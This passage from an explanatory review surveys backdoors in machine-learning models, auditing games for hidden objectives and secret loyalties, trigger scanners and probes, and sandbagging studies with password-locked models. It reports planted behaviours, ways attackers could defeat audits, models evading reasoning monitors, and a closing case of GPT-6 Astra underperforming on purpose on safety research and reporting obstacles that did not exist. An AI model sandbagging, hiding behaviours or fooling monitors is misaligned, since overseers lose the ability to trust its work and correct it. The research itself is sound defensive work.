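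This matters most when a customer adapts a cleaned model using data that an attacker can reach. But Min and colleagues also reactivated the backdoors without changing the cleaned model's weights, by adding small, specially computed changes to images that contained the trigger.

One procedure did resist retraining, in which the defender trained the model on images that contained the real trigger, each with its correct label. This supports the explanation that the training examples have to include the trigger, but a defender who can do this has already found it. Min and colleagues therefore proposed a method that uses an estimated trigger and pushes the model's weights further from the backdoored version. It made the backdoors considerably harder to revive. The experiments used small image classifiers with ordinary poisoned backdoors, and the results may not carry over to language models. They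 do suggest that the most durable way to remove a backdoor by training depends on finding the trigger first, or at least estimating it well.

### Keeping the backdoor out

A customer who can't clean a finished model might instead control how the supplier makes it. Suppose the bank specifies the training algorithm and the data, and hires Snoogle only for its computers. Cryptographers have methods for proving that a long computation followed its instructions, and checking the proof takes far less work than running the computation. Snoogle would return the classifier with such a proof. If Snoogle had departed from the instructions, the bank's check would almost certainly fail.

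The proof also has to cover the random numbers, because Snoogle can plant the random Fourier features backdoor by tampering with them alone. Goldwasser and colleagues list three remedies: the bank can supply the numbers, Snoogle can prove that it drew them properly, or a group of servers can generate them jointly.

Joint generation relies on *coin-flipping protocols*, which date from the early 1980s. In a simple version, each server chooses a random string of bits and publishes a commitment, which hides the string but prevents the server from changing it later. Once every server has done this, they open the commitments and combine the strings, giving a 1 in each position where an odd number of strings have a 1. If every server opens its commitment, one honest server is enough to make the result random, because the others had to commit before seeing its string.

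Generating the random numbers jointly also protects the supplier, because a customer who supplied all of them could plant a backdoor through them, just as Snoogle could. If an evaluator and a developer don't trust each other, neither should control the randomness alone.

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues judged that producing the proof would take the supplier considerably more work than the training, though they hoped the technology would mature. That much extra work would be hard to accept for a large language model, which is already extremely expensive to train. Supplying or jointly generating the random numbers takes little work by comparison, but without a proof the customer can't be sure the supplier used them.

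Goldwasser and colleagues consider another limitation more serious and leave it to future work. Verified training works when the customer decides how to train the model and the supplier only provides computing power, but many customers also need the supplier's expertise. If Snoogle chooses the data, it can include poisoned examples, and the proof will correctly confirm that Snoogle trained the model on them. If Snoogle designs the network, it can include a signature checker.

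Developers of large language models usually choose the data, the network and the training method themselves, so a proof of training would show an evaluator only that the developer followed its own description of the process. The evaluator would still have to read the code and screen the data to judge whether that process was safe. The developer may not know whether it was safe either. If an outsider plants poisoned pages on the web and an honest developer's crawler collects them, the developer can follow its description exactly, prove it, and still release a model with a backdoor.

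## How often do auditors find behaviour planted in language models?

When checking how a model was made can't rule out a backdoor, auditors have to look for one in the finished model. Researchers measure their success with experiments called auditing games. One team trains a *model organism*, which is a model with a known flaw planted in it, and a team of auditors tries to find the flaw without being told what it is. Real audits can't measure how well auditors do, because nobody can count the planted behaviours that they missed.

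How often auditors find planted behaviour depends heavily on the rules of the auditing game. Auditors may see only the model's answers, or they may also get its weights and training data. They may be told that something could be wrong, or that the model favours a particular person. The people who plant the behaviour decide how often it appears in ordinary use and whether to train the model to deny it. Most of these games involve a hidden behaviour or aim, but in some the auditors look for an ability that the model conceals.

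### From human teams to automated investigators

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) introduced the blind protocol that several later studies build on. They gave a model a hidden reward-hacking objective, which was to get high scores by exploiting flaws in how its answers were graded, and then trained it to conceal this. The auditing teams had different levels of access. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, report that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Lamerton and Roger, methods based on sparse autoencoders could recover it, while asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into a long list of features, many of which a person can interpret.

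Three of the four teams found the flaw, but they all studied the same model, so this isn't a success rate for auditors in general. The result doesn't show whether the auditors were skilled or the flaw was easy to find. The teams also can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with a language-model agent that could chat with the model being audited, analyse data and use interpretability tools. The agent solved the same game in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and often failed because it kept pursuing an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%.

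That gain is smaller than it looks, because four independent attempts at 13% each would include at least one success about 43% of the time. The agents may have shared blind spots, or the step that combined their findings may sometimes have missed the right answer.

### Fifty-six models and one investigator

An automated investigator can repeat an audit many times on many models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 models. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation. Others need a particular context. One model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers, and another expresses scepticism about regulating AI when the user brings up specific legislation.

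The four versions come from two ways of planting a behaviour and two ways of concealing it. Some models learned from demonstrations, 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour. Others learned from 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had shown it. Both kinds often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder method used transcripts with the disclosures edited out. The stronger method, KTO, also used the original transcripts as examples of what to avoid.

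The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from October 2025. It could always set the suspect model's instructions and talk to it, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and an attempt succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. The investigator made 16 attempts for each combination of suspect model and tool.

Three of the extra tools change how the investigator prompts the model. *Text completion* drops the chat format and lets the model continue raw text. *User sampling* makes the model write the user's next message. *Prefilling* sets the opening words of the model's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues also built "scaffolded" versions, in which a second language model writes many varied inputs and the investigator receives all the results.

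| What the investigator had | Attempts that found the behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat plus one plain prompting tool | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat plus scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat plus scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat plus scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat plus transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat plus "honesty steering" | 22.3% |

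Honesty steering is a white-box tool that adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity to make its answers more honest. No white-box tool matched the scaffolded black-box tools. The two best white-box tools were another kind of steering and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to describe a second model's internal activity in words. Each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

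Giving auditors the weights may still help despite this result. The activation oracles and sparse autoencoders examined the model's activity on only 50 general-purpose prompts, and a behaviour that doesn't operate on any of them may leave little trace to read. The comparison also tests particular tools used by a particular agent, and an auditor with the weights could use every black-box tool as well.

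#### Documents reveal more than demonstrations

How a model was trained mattered as much as which tools the investigator used. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models that had learned the planted behaviour from documents and had the milder concealment training. It succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on models that had learned the behaviour from demonstrations and had the stronger concealment training. On those models, nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

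The difference between document-taught and demonstration-taught models is clearest with scaffolded text completion. It found 86.6% of document-taught behaviours after the milder concealment training and 82.6% after the stronger. Its overall average was 58%, which implies that it found only about 31% of behaviours in demonstration-taught models.

A likely reason is that a document-taught model has learned written descriptions of its own behaviour. Text completion can bring out these descriptions because the model was trained on that kind of text. A model taught by demonstrations learns how to act but is given no description to repeat. The document-taught models also disclosed their behaviour more readily, even after training against disclosure. And the documents may leave clearer traces inside the network, since Minder and colleagues (2025) found that simple interpretability methods could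 expose the training data of some such models.

An attacker who can choose the method would presumably use demonstrations and strong concealment. The lower figure is the better estimate of how often that attacker's planted behaviour would be found, though only for these behaviours and this investigator.

#### Good tools that don't help

A tool can produce useful evidence without helping the investigator reach the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to three problems.

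One reason audits failed was that the investigator did not use its tools. It never used plain text completion in two thirds of the attempts that offered it. An investigator with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time on the document-taught behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed.

Tools could also distract investigators. Those that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. They identified models that defer to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found the animal-welfare behaviour in only 37, compared with 60. Honesty steering led models to report faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on them.

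Sometimes the investigator had the right evidence but couldn't interpret it. One model hard-codes the answers to tests and presents the code as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder surfaced features about the input and output formats of programming problems, a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. In other cases a hint was enough. On the document-taught model with milder concealment, the investigator found the scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 15 with scaffolded text completion.

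A more capable investigator might close some of this gap. But the scoring overstates the investigator's ability, because the investigator can make nine wrong guesses and still succeed, and every model it examines has a planted behaviour. A real auditor who brings a developer ten possible flaws still has to establish which of them exist.

In a 2026 game, Anthropic had a human auditor, working with an automated agent, try to pick out three saboteurs from a group that also contained two harmless models, so false alarms were possible. The saboteurs did things like delete data or make damaging changes to code, generally only when used inside Anthropic. Nobody had trained them to hide this, and Anthropic describes the game as a test of basic cases. Even a perfect score would be little evidence of how well auditors can detect models trained for concealment.

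### When the auditor doesn't know whom the model favours

The secret loyalties that Lamerton and Roger planted were narrower than most AuditBench behaviours. Their models encouraged a user to take extreme action, such as political violence, if the user already held extreme views and the action would benefit one particular politician. Otherwise they acted as ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the intended situations at all three model sizes (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters). It appeared at most once in 100 conversations about a different politician.

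The auditors could send prompts and control the text the model continued from, but couldn't inspect its weights. Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditors knew. At the lowest level, they knew only that a model might have a hidden objective, and at the next, that it might be secretly loyal to someone. Above that, they knew either the circumstances that triggered the loyalty or the name of the politician, and at the highest level they knew both.

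One part of the audit consisted of five fixed tests. The auditors questioned the model directly, prefilled its answer, prefilled a private "scratchpad" where it would plan an answer, had it continue raw text, and had it write both sides of a conversation. Each test used ten prompts, each run three times.

These tests detected nothing in 1,350 answers from the three main models when the auditors didn't know the politician's name, even though they knew the exact circumstances for a third of those answers. When the auditors had the name, only 7 of the 15 combinations of test and model detected anything. The best result was 17%, or 5 answers out of 30, from directly questioning the 7-billion-parameter model.

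Petri did no better when Lamerton and Roger used it to run 20 automated audits of each model at each level of knowledge. Below the highest level, its scores for the loyal models were mostly indistinguishable from its scores for untouched ones. At the highest level, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of audits. But an untouched 1.5-billion-parameter model produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits, more than its loyal counterpart. Small models apparently go along with extreme requests for many reasons, so a bad answer doesn't prove that a model has a planted loyalty.

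Auditors can deal with this by repeating the audit with other politicians' names. When Lamerton and Roger did so for the 7-billion-parameter model, the real beneficiary stood out on three of Petri's four scores. Testing every plausible beneficiary in every plausible situation would take two million audits if there were 1,000 beneficiaries and 100 situations, and each pairing were audited 20 times.

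These figures probably understate what a determined auditor or attacker could do. The auditors had few attempts and no white-box tools. The loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own test conversations, but Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better training data could fix this.

#### Screening the training data

Screening the training data worked better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each of several training sets and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5. The table shows the results for the three lowest shares of poisoned data.

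| Poisoned share | Samples rated 5 | Poisoned samples among them | Poisoned samples expected in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 (71%) | 12 or 13 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 (60%) | About 6 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 (33%) | About 3 |

The percentages fall as the poison gets rarer, but they are based on 15 flagged conversations in total, so the exact trend could easily be due to chance. The last column suggests the screen gave its top rating to between a third and a half of the poisoned conversations. Lamerton and Roger argue this is enough, since one flagged conversation can start an investigation.

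The method works only if the sample contains poisoned data. If poisoned documents were as rare as in Souly and colleagues' largest pretraining experiment, about one in 6,000 random samples of 100 documents would include one. The poisoned data here was also unusually easy to spot, because it showed an assistant encouraging violence. Lamerton and Roger warn that attackers may be able to craft data that looks innocent but still passes on a behaviour.

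Models trained at these lower shares were even harder to audit from outside. They still showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of the intended situations, but each fixed test revealed it in at most about 3% of answers, even when the auditors knew the politician's name.

### What auditors gain by looking inside

Lamerton and Roger suggest that white-box methods might succeed where theirs failed, and cite earlier work on *linear probes*. A probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers that represent a model's internal activity at some point, and raises an alarm if the total is too high. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained probes on generic pairs of contrasting examples and found that the probes could detect when a model with a known backdoor was about to misbehave.

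However, a probe can detect a backdoor only while the model is processing a trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) object in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that auditors don't usually have prompts that trigger the backdoor. Probes therefore suit runtime detection better than an audit before release. It is also unclear whether probes would work on a model trained to evade them.

An auditor who can recognise a trigger may still not know how the backdoor works. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Features from sparse autoencoders separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But switching off many of the features that responded to the trigger rarely stopped the change of language, and switching them on rarely caused it.

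#### Searching for the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner for auditors who have the model but no triggering prompts. It relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner gives the model only the formatting marker that normally comes just before a user's message and has it generate text under 510 different sampling settings. It then searches the outputs for strings that recur.

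The scanner treats each string as a candidate trigger. It places the string in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs: the model processes the string almost separately from the question, the model's output becomes less varied, and its usual answer becomes unlikely. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's answers.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner didn't always need the exact trigger. For example, one small model misbehaved about half the time when the prompt contained only one of the trigger's five tokens.

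The scanner also found 5 of 6 backdoors that made models write insecure code. It confirmed these by counting security flaws in the code, so this version depended on the auditors guessing what kind of harm to look for. The scanner is designed for fixed triggers and may miss a backdoor that responds to a topic or situation.

*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to recover triggers defined by meaning, such as any sign that the year is 2028. The researchers searched for changes to the model's internal activity that would produce the bad behaviour, then compared those changes with interpretable features to infer the trigger's meaning. The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

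Khilar's weight-reading method doesn't require a guess about the behaviour. Khilar also fixed the rule before building some of the triggers used to test it, so the rule is less likely to have been tuned to the answers.

#### Comparing the model with a clean one

Another approach needs a second model that the auditor trusts. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train the trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and examines the ones where they differ most.

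The trigger doesn't have to be among these prompts, because the difference also grows on related ones. For example, if a model reacts to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, an ordinary question about the books may stand out. Haselhorst and colleagues sorted 518 groups of prompts in this way for each suspect model. The method scored between 0.30 and 0.74 on eight backdoored models, where a perfect ranking of the ten most suspicious groups scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.01 to 0.02. They deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain some. This assumption seems reasonable for a trigger about Harry Potter, but less so for a random password.

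#### Guessing the behaviour

An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour but doesn't know what triggers it can try to teach the model that behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train the model on blatant examples of the behaviour while letting only a small, random share of its weights change. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should learn it more easily.

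Kane and colleagues first compared prompting with limited training on five pairs of models. In each pair, one model misbehaved only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. Ten prompting attacks couldn't tell the paired models apart, but limited training could. Training on examples that were merely related to the planted behaviour also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they were based on. The researchers had chosen those seven partly because they showed their behaviour clearly, so they may have been easier cases.

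The method also worked on a flaw that nobody had planted. An earlier large-scale search had shown that the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When only 5% of the adjustable weights could change, the model's score for this behaviour was 64% of its score when all of them could. For two behaviours the search had not found, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the corresponding figure was 0%.

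The share of weights that can change has to be right, because the model learns nothing if the share is too small, and any model learns the behaviour if it is too large. Auditors therefore need clean models or unrelated behaviours for comparison. Kane and colleagues haven't tested the method against others in a realistic audit. The method would be of little use to an auditor who has never thought of the behaviour.

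### Attackers who know the audit

In most of these results, the people who planted the behaviour didn't try to defeat the auditors' specific method. Results have varied when researchers tested attackers who did.

In all eight models that Khilar trained to defeat the weight-reading method, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place in the network. The method missed it because it takes the strongest signal from the whole network, and another signal was stronger. A defender could try combining the signals from each place differently, but the attacker could then train a model to defeat that approach too.

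Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who kept the suspect model's internal activity close to that of the publicly available clean model. This attacker couldn't hide the backdoor without weakening it. That is a better result for the defender, but the test covered only one natural attack, and a different one might succeed.

In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) tested a black-box method for screening individual inputs to a text classifier. The auditor asks the classifier for a short explanation with each label and checks whether the explanation reflects the text. With false alarms capped at 5%, the method missed fewer than 2% of attacks in 37 of 40 settings. When the attacker also trained the classifier to give plausible explanations, the method missed between 69% and 92% of attacks, even with the cap raised to 10%. A more elaborate check reduced this to between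 46% and 63%. This harder test covered only one model and one task, on which the original method had already been weakest, so the drop in detection may be smaller elsewhere.

A detector can also lose accuracy when someone else builds the backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two earlier scanners on their own poisoned models and got lower detection rates than the original papers claimed. Haselhorst and colleagues examined one of their own backdoored models and found only weak signs of the memorisation that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on. Researchers who both plant the flaws and design the detector can easily end up with flaws that suit it, even if they are trying to be fair.

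### How far the results reach

Success rates range from 0% for Lamerton and Roger's less informed auditors to 87% for the best tool on AuditBench's easiest models. Differences in access explain only part of this range, since both figures come from black-box methods. Some behaviours are also easier to find than others. An investigator can notice flattery in almost any conversation, but a loyalty to one politician appears only when the conversation involves the right person in the right circumstances. If Sheshadri and colleagues had chosen 14 narrow loyalties, their average would probably have been much lower.

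Prior knowledge helps most when it reduces the number of possibilities the auditor has to try. The fixed tests detected nothing until the auditor knew the politician's name, and then made a few detections. Kane and colleagues' method works without knowing the trigger, but the auditor has to guess the behaviour instead. Activation matching requires neither the trigger nor a guess at the behaviour, but it requires a trustworthy model for comparison.

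A well-funded attacker could take several steps that the teams that planted these behaviours mostly didn't. AuditBench's models and investigator are public, so an attacker could run the same audit before release and keep retraining until it found nothing. Most of the planted behaviours came from short additional training on a narrow subject, which Minder and colleagues showed changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity. An attacker who controls the whole training process could spread the behaviour more widely. None of these studies used the cryptographic constructions that make a trigger infeasible to find.

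Such an attacker might also make the behaviour depend on signs of real use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how well Petri's coding audits pass for real work. The audits scored 4.6% on their measure of realism, and 32.8% when the auditor had genuine instructions, tool definitions and code. Even then, a model could in principle tell many of the audits from ordinary use.

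The auditors also had limited resources. AuditBench's investigator had to stop after 25,000 tokens, and Lamerton and Roger's auditors got 30 answers per test. A developer checking an important model could use thousands of times these resources and examine the weights and training data together. No published auditing game has given both sides resources on that scale, so current success rates don't show which side would gain more from them.

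## Are hidden abilities easier to expose than hidden aims?

Developers often decide how to release a model by testing whether it can do something dangerous, such as break into computer systems. If it fails the tests, they may release it with fewer safeguards. This assumes that the model was doing its best. *Sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, can make a dangerous model look incapable. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's 2026 risk report covers both the possibility that people instruct a model to do worse on dangerous-capability tests and the possibility that the model chooses to.

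An evaluator looking for a concealed ability knows what to look for because they chose the task. Many tasks also have checkable answers, so the evaluator can train the model to answer correctly and see whether its score jumps. An auditor who doesn't know whom a model is loyal to has no correct answers to train it on. Kane and colleagues' limited training is the closest equivalent, but the auditor has to guess the behaviour first.

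### Models with a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested how well hidden abilities can be recovered. They made *password-locked models* by training capable models to give strong answers when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The experimenters can measure the hidden ability by typing the password, then check how much of it somebody can recover without the password.

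Most of the locked models had about 7 billion parameters. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Recovering it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution.

Demonstrations from one subject usually also unlocked the model's hidden abilities in the others, even when each subject had its own password, though results varied on MMLU.

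The method worked less well when the demonstrations were poor. Training on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, left the locked models well short of their full ability on several tasks, no matter how many answers Greenblatt and colleagues used. They point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 safety evaluation of Claude 3, which tested weapons-related and cyber abilities partly by training the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Those demonstrations may not have been good enough to bring out everything the newer model could do.

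Greenblatt and colleagues added most of their locks in a short burst of training at the end, and such changes may be easy to undo. When they instead trained very small models from scratch with the lock in place, unlocking took two to four times as many demonstrations but still worked.

### The sandbagging games

These experiments tested whether training could recover an ability that the experimenters knew was there, but an evaluator usually doesn't know whether a model has a hidden ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked evaluators to work out which of five models were sandbagging. The researchers came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI.

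A red team of three or four people prepared the models, and a blue team of the same size investigated them. The red team also chose the tests:

- BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles
- BigCodeBench, which asks the model to complete computer programs
- GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions
- Intercode CTF, a series of hacking challenges
- tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent

A model counted as sandbagging if a password improved its score on at least one test by at least 10 percentage points. The red team made two such models by training Llama 3.3 70B to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar imitated the smaller model broadly, and Oak did so only on the hacking challenges. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team gave them features that might look suspicious. The red team could not train any model directly against white-box detectors.

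To win outright, the blue team had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to both sandbaggers and at most 50% to every honest model. It also had to support each accusation with evidence that a referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for legibility. The team had 160 person-hours for a first phase without training and 80 more for a second phase in which it could train the models.

| Model | What it was | Credence after phase 1 | Credence after phase 2 | Final result |
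| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Sandbagged broadly | 25% | 96% | Caught |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% | Missed |
| Baobab | Honest; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% | Wrongly accused |
| Maple | Honest; sometimes changed language while reasoning | 91% | 49% | Cleared |
| Yew | Honest; a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% | Wrongly accused |

The blue team lost both phases, with one correct verdict in the first and two in the second. After the first phase, it declared Cedar the only model fit for release. Even its correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because it was most suspicious of Oak's reasoning puzzles, where Oak wasn't sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues think the scoring rules probably led the team to exaggerate its confidence. But the team would still have been wrong about Cedar if it had reported less confidence.

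#### Reading and prompting

The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers, which contained the kinds of mistakes a weaker model makes. The team's automated reading tools also flagged honest models too readily. One flagged Baobab's score of almost exactly 50% on the science questions as a possible sign of calculated underperformance. The team also found Yew's behaviour suspicious, although Yew was a padded copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the team's trusted comparison model.

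Prompting misled the team further. They tried worked examples and sixteen sets of instructions, including some, such as Bible verses, that shouldn't have helped an honest model. But honest models sometimes improved too, for no obvious reason, and Cedar improved less than Yew did.

The blue team had done better in an easier practice game, where it caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused no honest model. The sandbagger it caught had been trained on examples written by a model told to underperform, and it sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes. Training a sandbagger to imitate a model that is actually weaker removes that clue.

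#### Probes

The blue team also trained probes to distinguish a model's internal activity during honest statements from its activity during dishonest ones. Cedar's probe scores were high across many tests, more consistently than any other model's. This was probably the best evidence from the first phase, but the team didn't trust it enough to act on it.

The blue team had some reason for doubt, because double negatives also set off the probes. The red team had expected this and had trained both Baobab and Oak to overuse double negatives. On Oak, the probes didn't detect the sandbagging at all, though the blue team's checks had indicated that it should disregard the probes for that model.

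#### Training on one demonstration

In the second phase, the blue team trained each model it was examining on a single correct solution from a stronger model, and repeated this for different tests. Cedar's scores rose sharply, with the largest gains where it had been sandbagging most, and the blue team changed its verdict.

The blue team ran out of time to train any model on the hacking challenges. When researchers trained Oak on them after the game, its score rose by about 35 points, which they believe would have persuaded the blue team that Oak was sandbagging. Training Oak on other tasks had revealed nothing, because Oak sandbagged only on hacking. So training on one subject doesn't dependably expose hidden abilities in others, as it did for Greenblatt and colleagues, and an evaluator may need a demonstration for each dangerous ability. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests,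 which had unlocked some sandbaggers in earlier work, didn't help with either model.

The blue team might not have won the game even with more time. It took Baobab's 10-point improvement on the science questions after one demonstration as evidence of sandbagging, but the trusted model also gained 10 points on some of the reasoning puzzles. Part of such a gain may come from how the team measured it. After training for many passes, the team kept the version that scored highest on the test, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

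The two games involved only ten models and one blue team, too few to estimate a detection rate. But the results show that bringing out a model's hidden ability can be easier than proving that the model was sandbagging.

### Did training reveal the ability or teach it?

A score can rise after training because the model stops holding back or because it has learned something new. The clearest example is tic-tac-toe, where the opponent always plays the same way, so a model can win every game by copying the winning moves from the demonstration. Most models' scores rose to nearly 100% after training, whether or not they had been sandbagging.

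Oak's result on the hacking challenges is harder to interpret. The password improved its score by only 13 points, so the lock can't explain about 22 of the 35 points it gained in training. Oak may have learned something from the demonstration, or it may have had some ability it didn't normally use even with the password.

The size of the training set gives some indication of whether training exposed a hidden ability or taught a new one. One programming solution can hardly teach a model to program, so if training on it produces a large gain across many problems, the model probably already had the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues even saw slight gains on two of four tasks after training locked models on the weak model's answers, which were no better than those the locked models already gave.

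*Excess description length*, a measure from *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), puts this more precisely. Let pᵢ₋₁ be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer yᵢ after training on the first i − 1 examples, and let p be the probability that the finished model gives to it. The measure is

Σ −log pᵢ₋₁(yᵢ) − Σ −log p(yᵢ)

The first sum is large if the model gave the correct answers low probability when it first saw them. Subtracting the second removes whatever the model still can't predict at the end. The difference estimates how much useful information the model has absorbed from the examples. If the score rises a lot but the model absorbs little information, that would suggest the ability was already there, though an evaluator would still have to decide what counts as little for a given task.

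The type of training doesn't show whether a model already had an ability either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that training on good demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would never otherwise have produced, while training on rewards may only strengthen what it could already do.

For some release decisions, it hardly matters whether training reveals a hidden ability or creates a new one, because a malicious user would gain a dangerous tool either way. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested whether such a user could train the model past the company's danger thresholds. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations.

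Counting abilities that an evaluator's training taught the model may overstate the danger if users can't train the model themselves. A cautious developer could accept that error and treat the score after training as the model's real ability. Taylor and colleagues recommend something close to this for now. They suggest training the model on the task being tested to remove any sandbagging, without first establishing that there is any. But a developer who does this may never learn that a model was concealing something, or who arranged it.

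### Without good demonstrations

Single demonstrations worked in the games because a stronger model could supply them. The most capable model in the world has no stronger model to learn from, and human experts can't demonstrate a dangerous task that none of them can do well. Open-ended research also has no standard solution to copy. Demonstrations from another model may also disrupt a reasoning model's problem-solving, which would lower its score for a reason unrelated to hiding its abilities.

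An evaluator who can still recognise a good answer can use reinforcement learning instead. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Greenblatt and colleagues used this method to recover most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining errors in code. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model was imitating a weak model that almost never succeeded.

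Training can't strengthen a success that never occurs. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues collected 640 answers in each of 50 rounds. If a model answered correctly once in a million attempts and did not improve between rounds, those 32,000 answers would have about a 3% chance of including a correct one. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that models trained to underperform can resist reinforcement learning, although good demonstrations quickly restore their abilities.

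All these models underperformed because somebody had trained them to. A model that sandbags to pursue its own aim might adapt by performing well whenever it recognises training and badly elsewhere. The experiments also didn't test locks built from cryptographic circuits. Training can expose hidden abilities without the trigger, but it might not get past such a lock.

### When the evaluator may not train the model

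An evaluator who has no demonstrations but can change the model's weights can try adding random noise to the weights. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that this could raise a sandbagging model's score and that it reliably separated sandbagging models from ordinary ones. Taylor and colleagues got much weaker results. The best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the original on tasks where their models sandbagged, and 1.04 times on tasks where the models performed well.

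Newer methods change specific parts of a model's internal activity. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) targets particular attention heads, the components that control which earlier words a model draws on, and uses 400 MMLU questions for supervision and tuning. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges that anyone with the access its techniques require could already use ordinary training. These methods may help explain how a model sandbags, but they are of little use to an outside evaluator who can only send prompts.

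That evaluator is in a worse position than the blue team in the first phase, because even the probes need white-box access. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, a monitor might catch it planning to underperform. Cedar and Oak did not need to plan, because training had already fixed when they would underperform, so the games may understate how well such monitoring can work.

Monitoring may be getting less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. OpenAI found that models in the same class as GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, could evade monitors of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, mainly when testers told them to. OpenAI also acknowledged in Astra's system card that it would probably miss any covert sandbagging.

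### Unplanned underperformance in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI later found that Astra was doing worse than it could on some of the company's own safety research, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Researchers noticed that Astra abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. One project was stuck for days until they switched to another model. In most of these sessions, Astra's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

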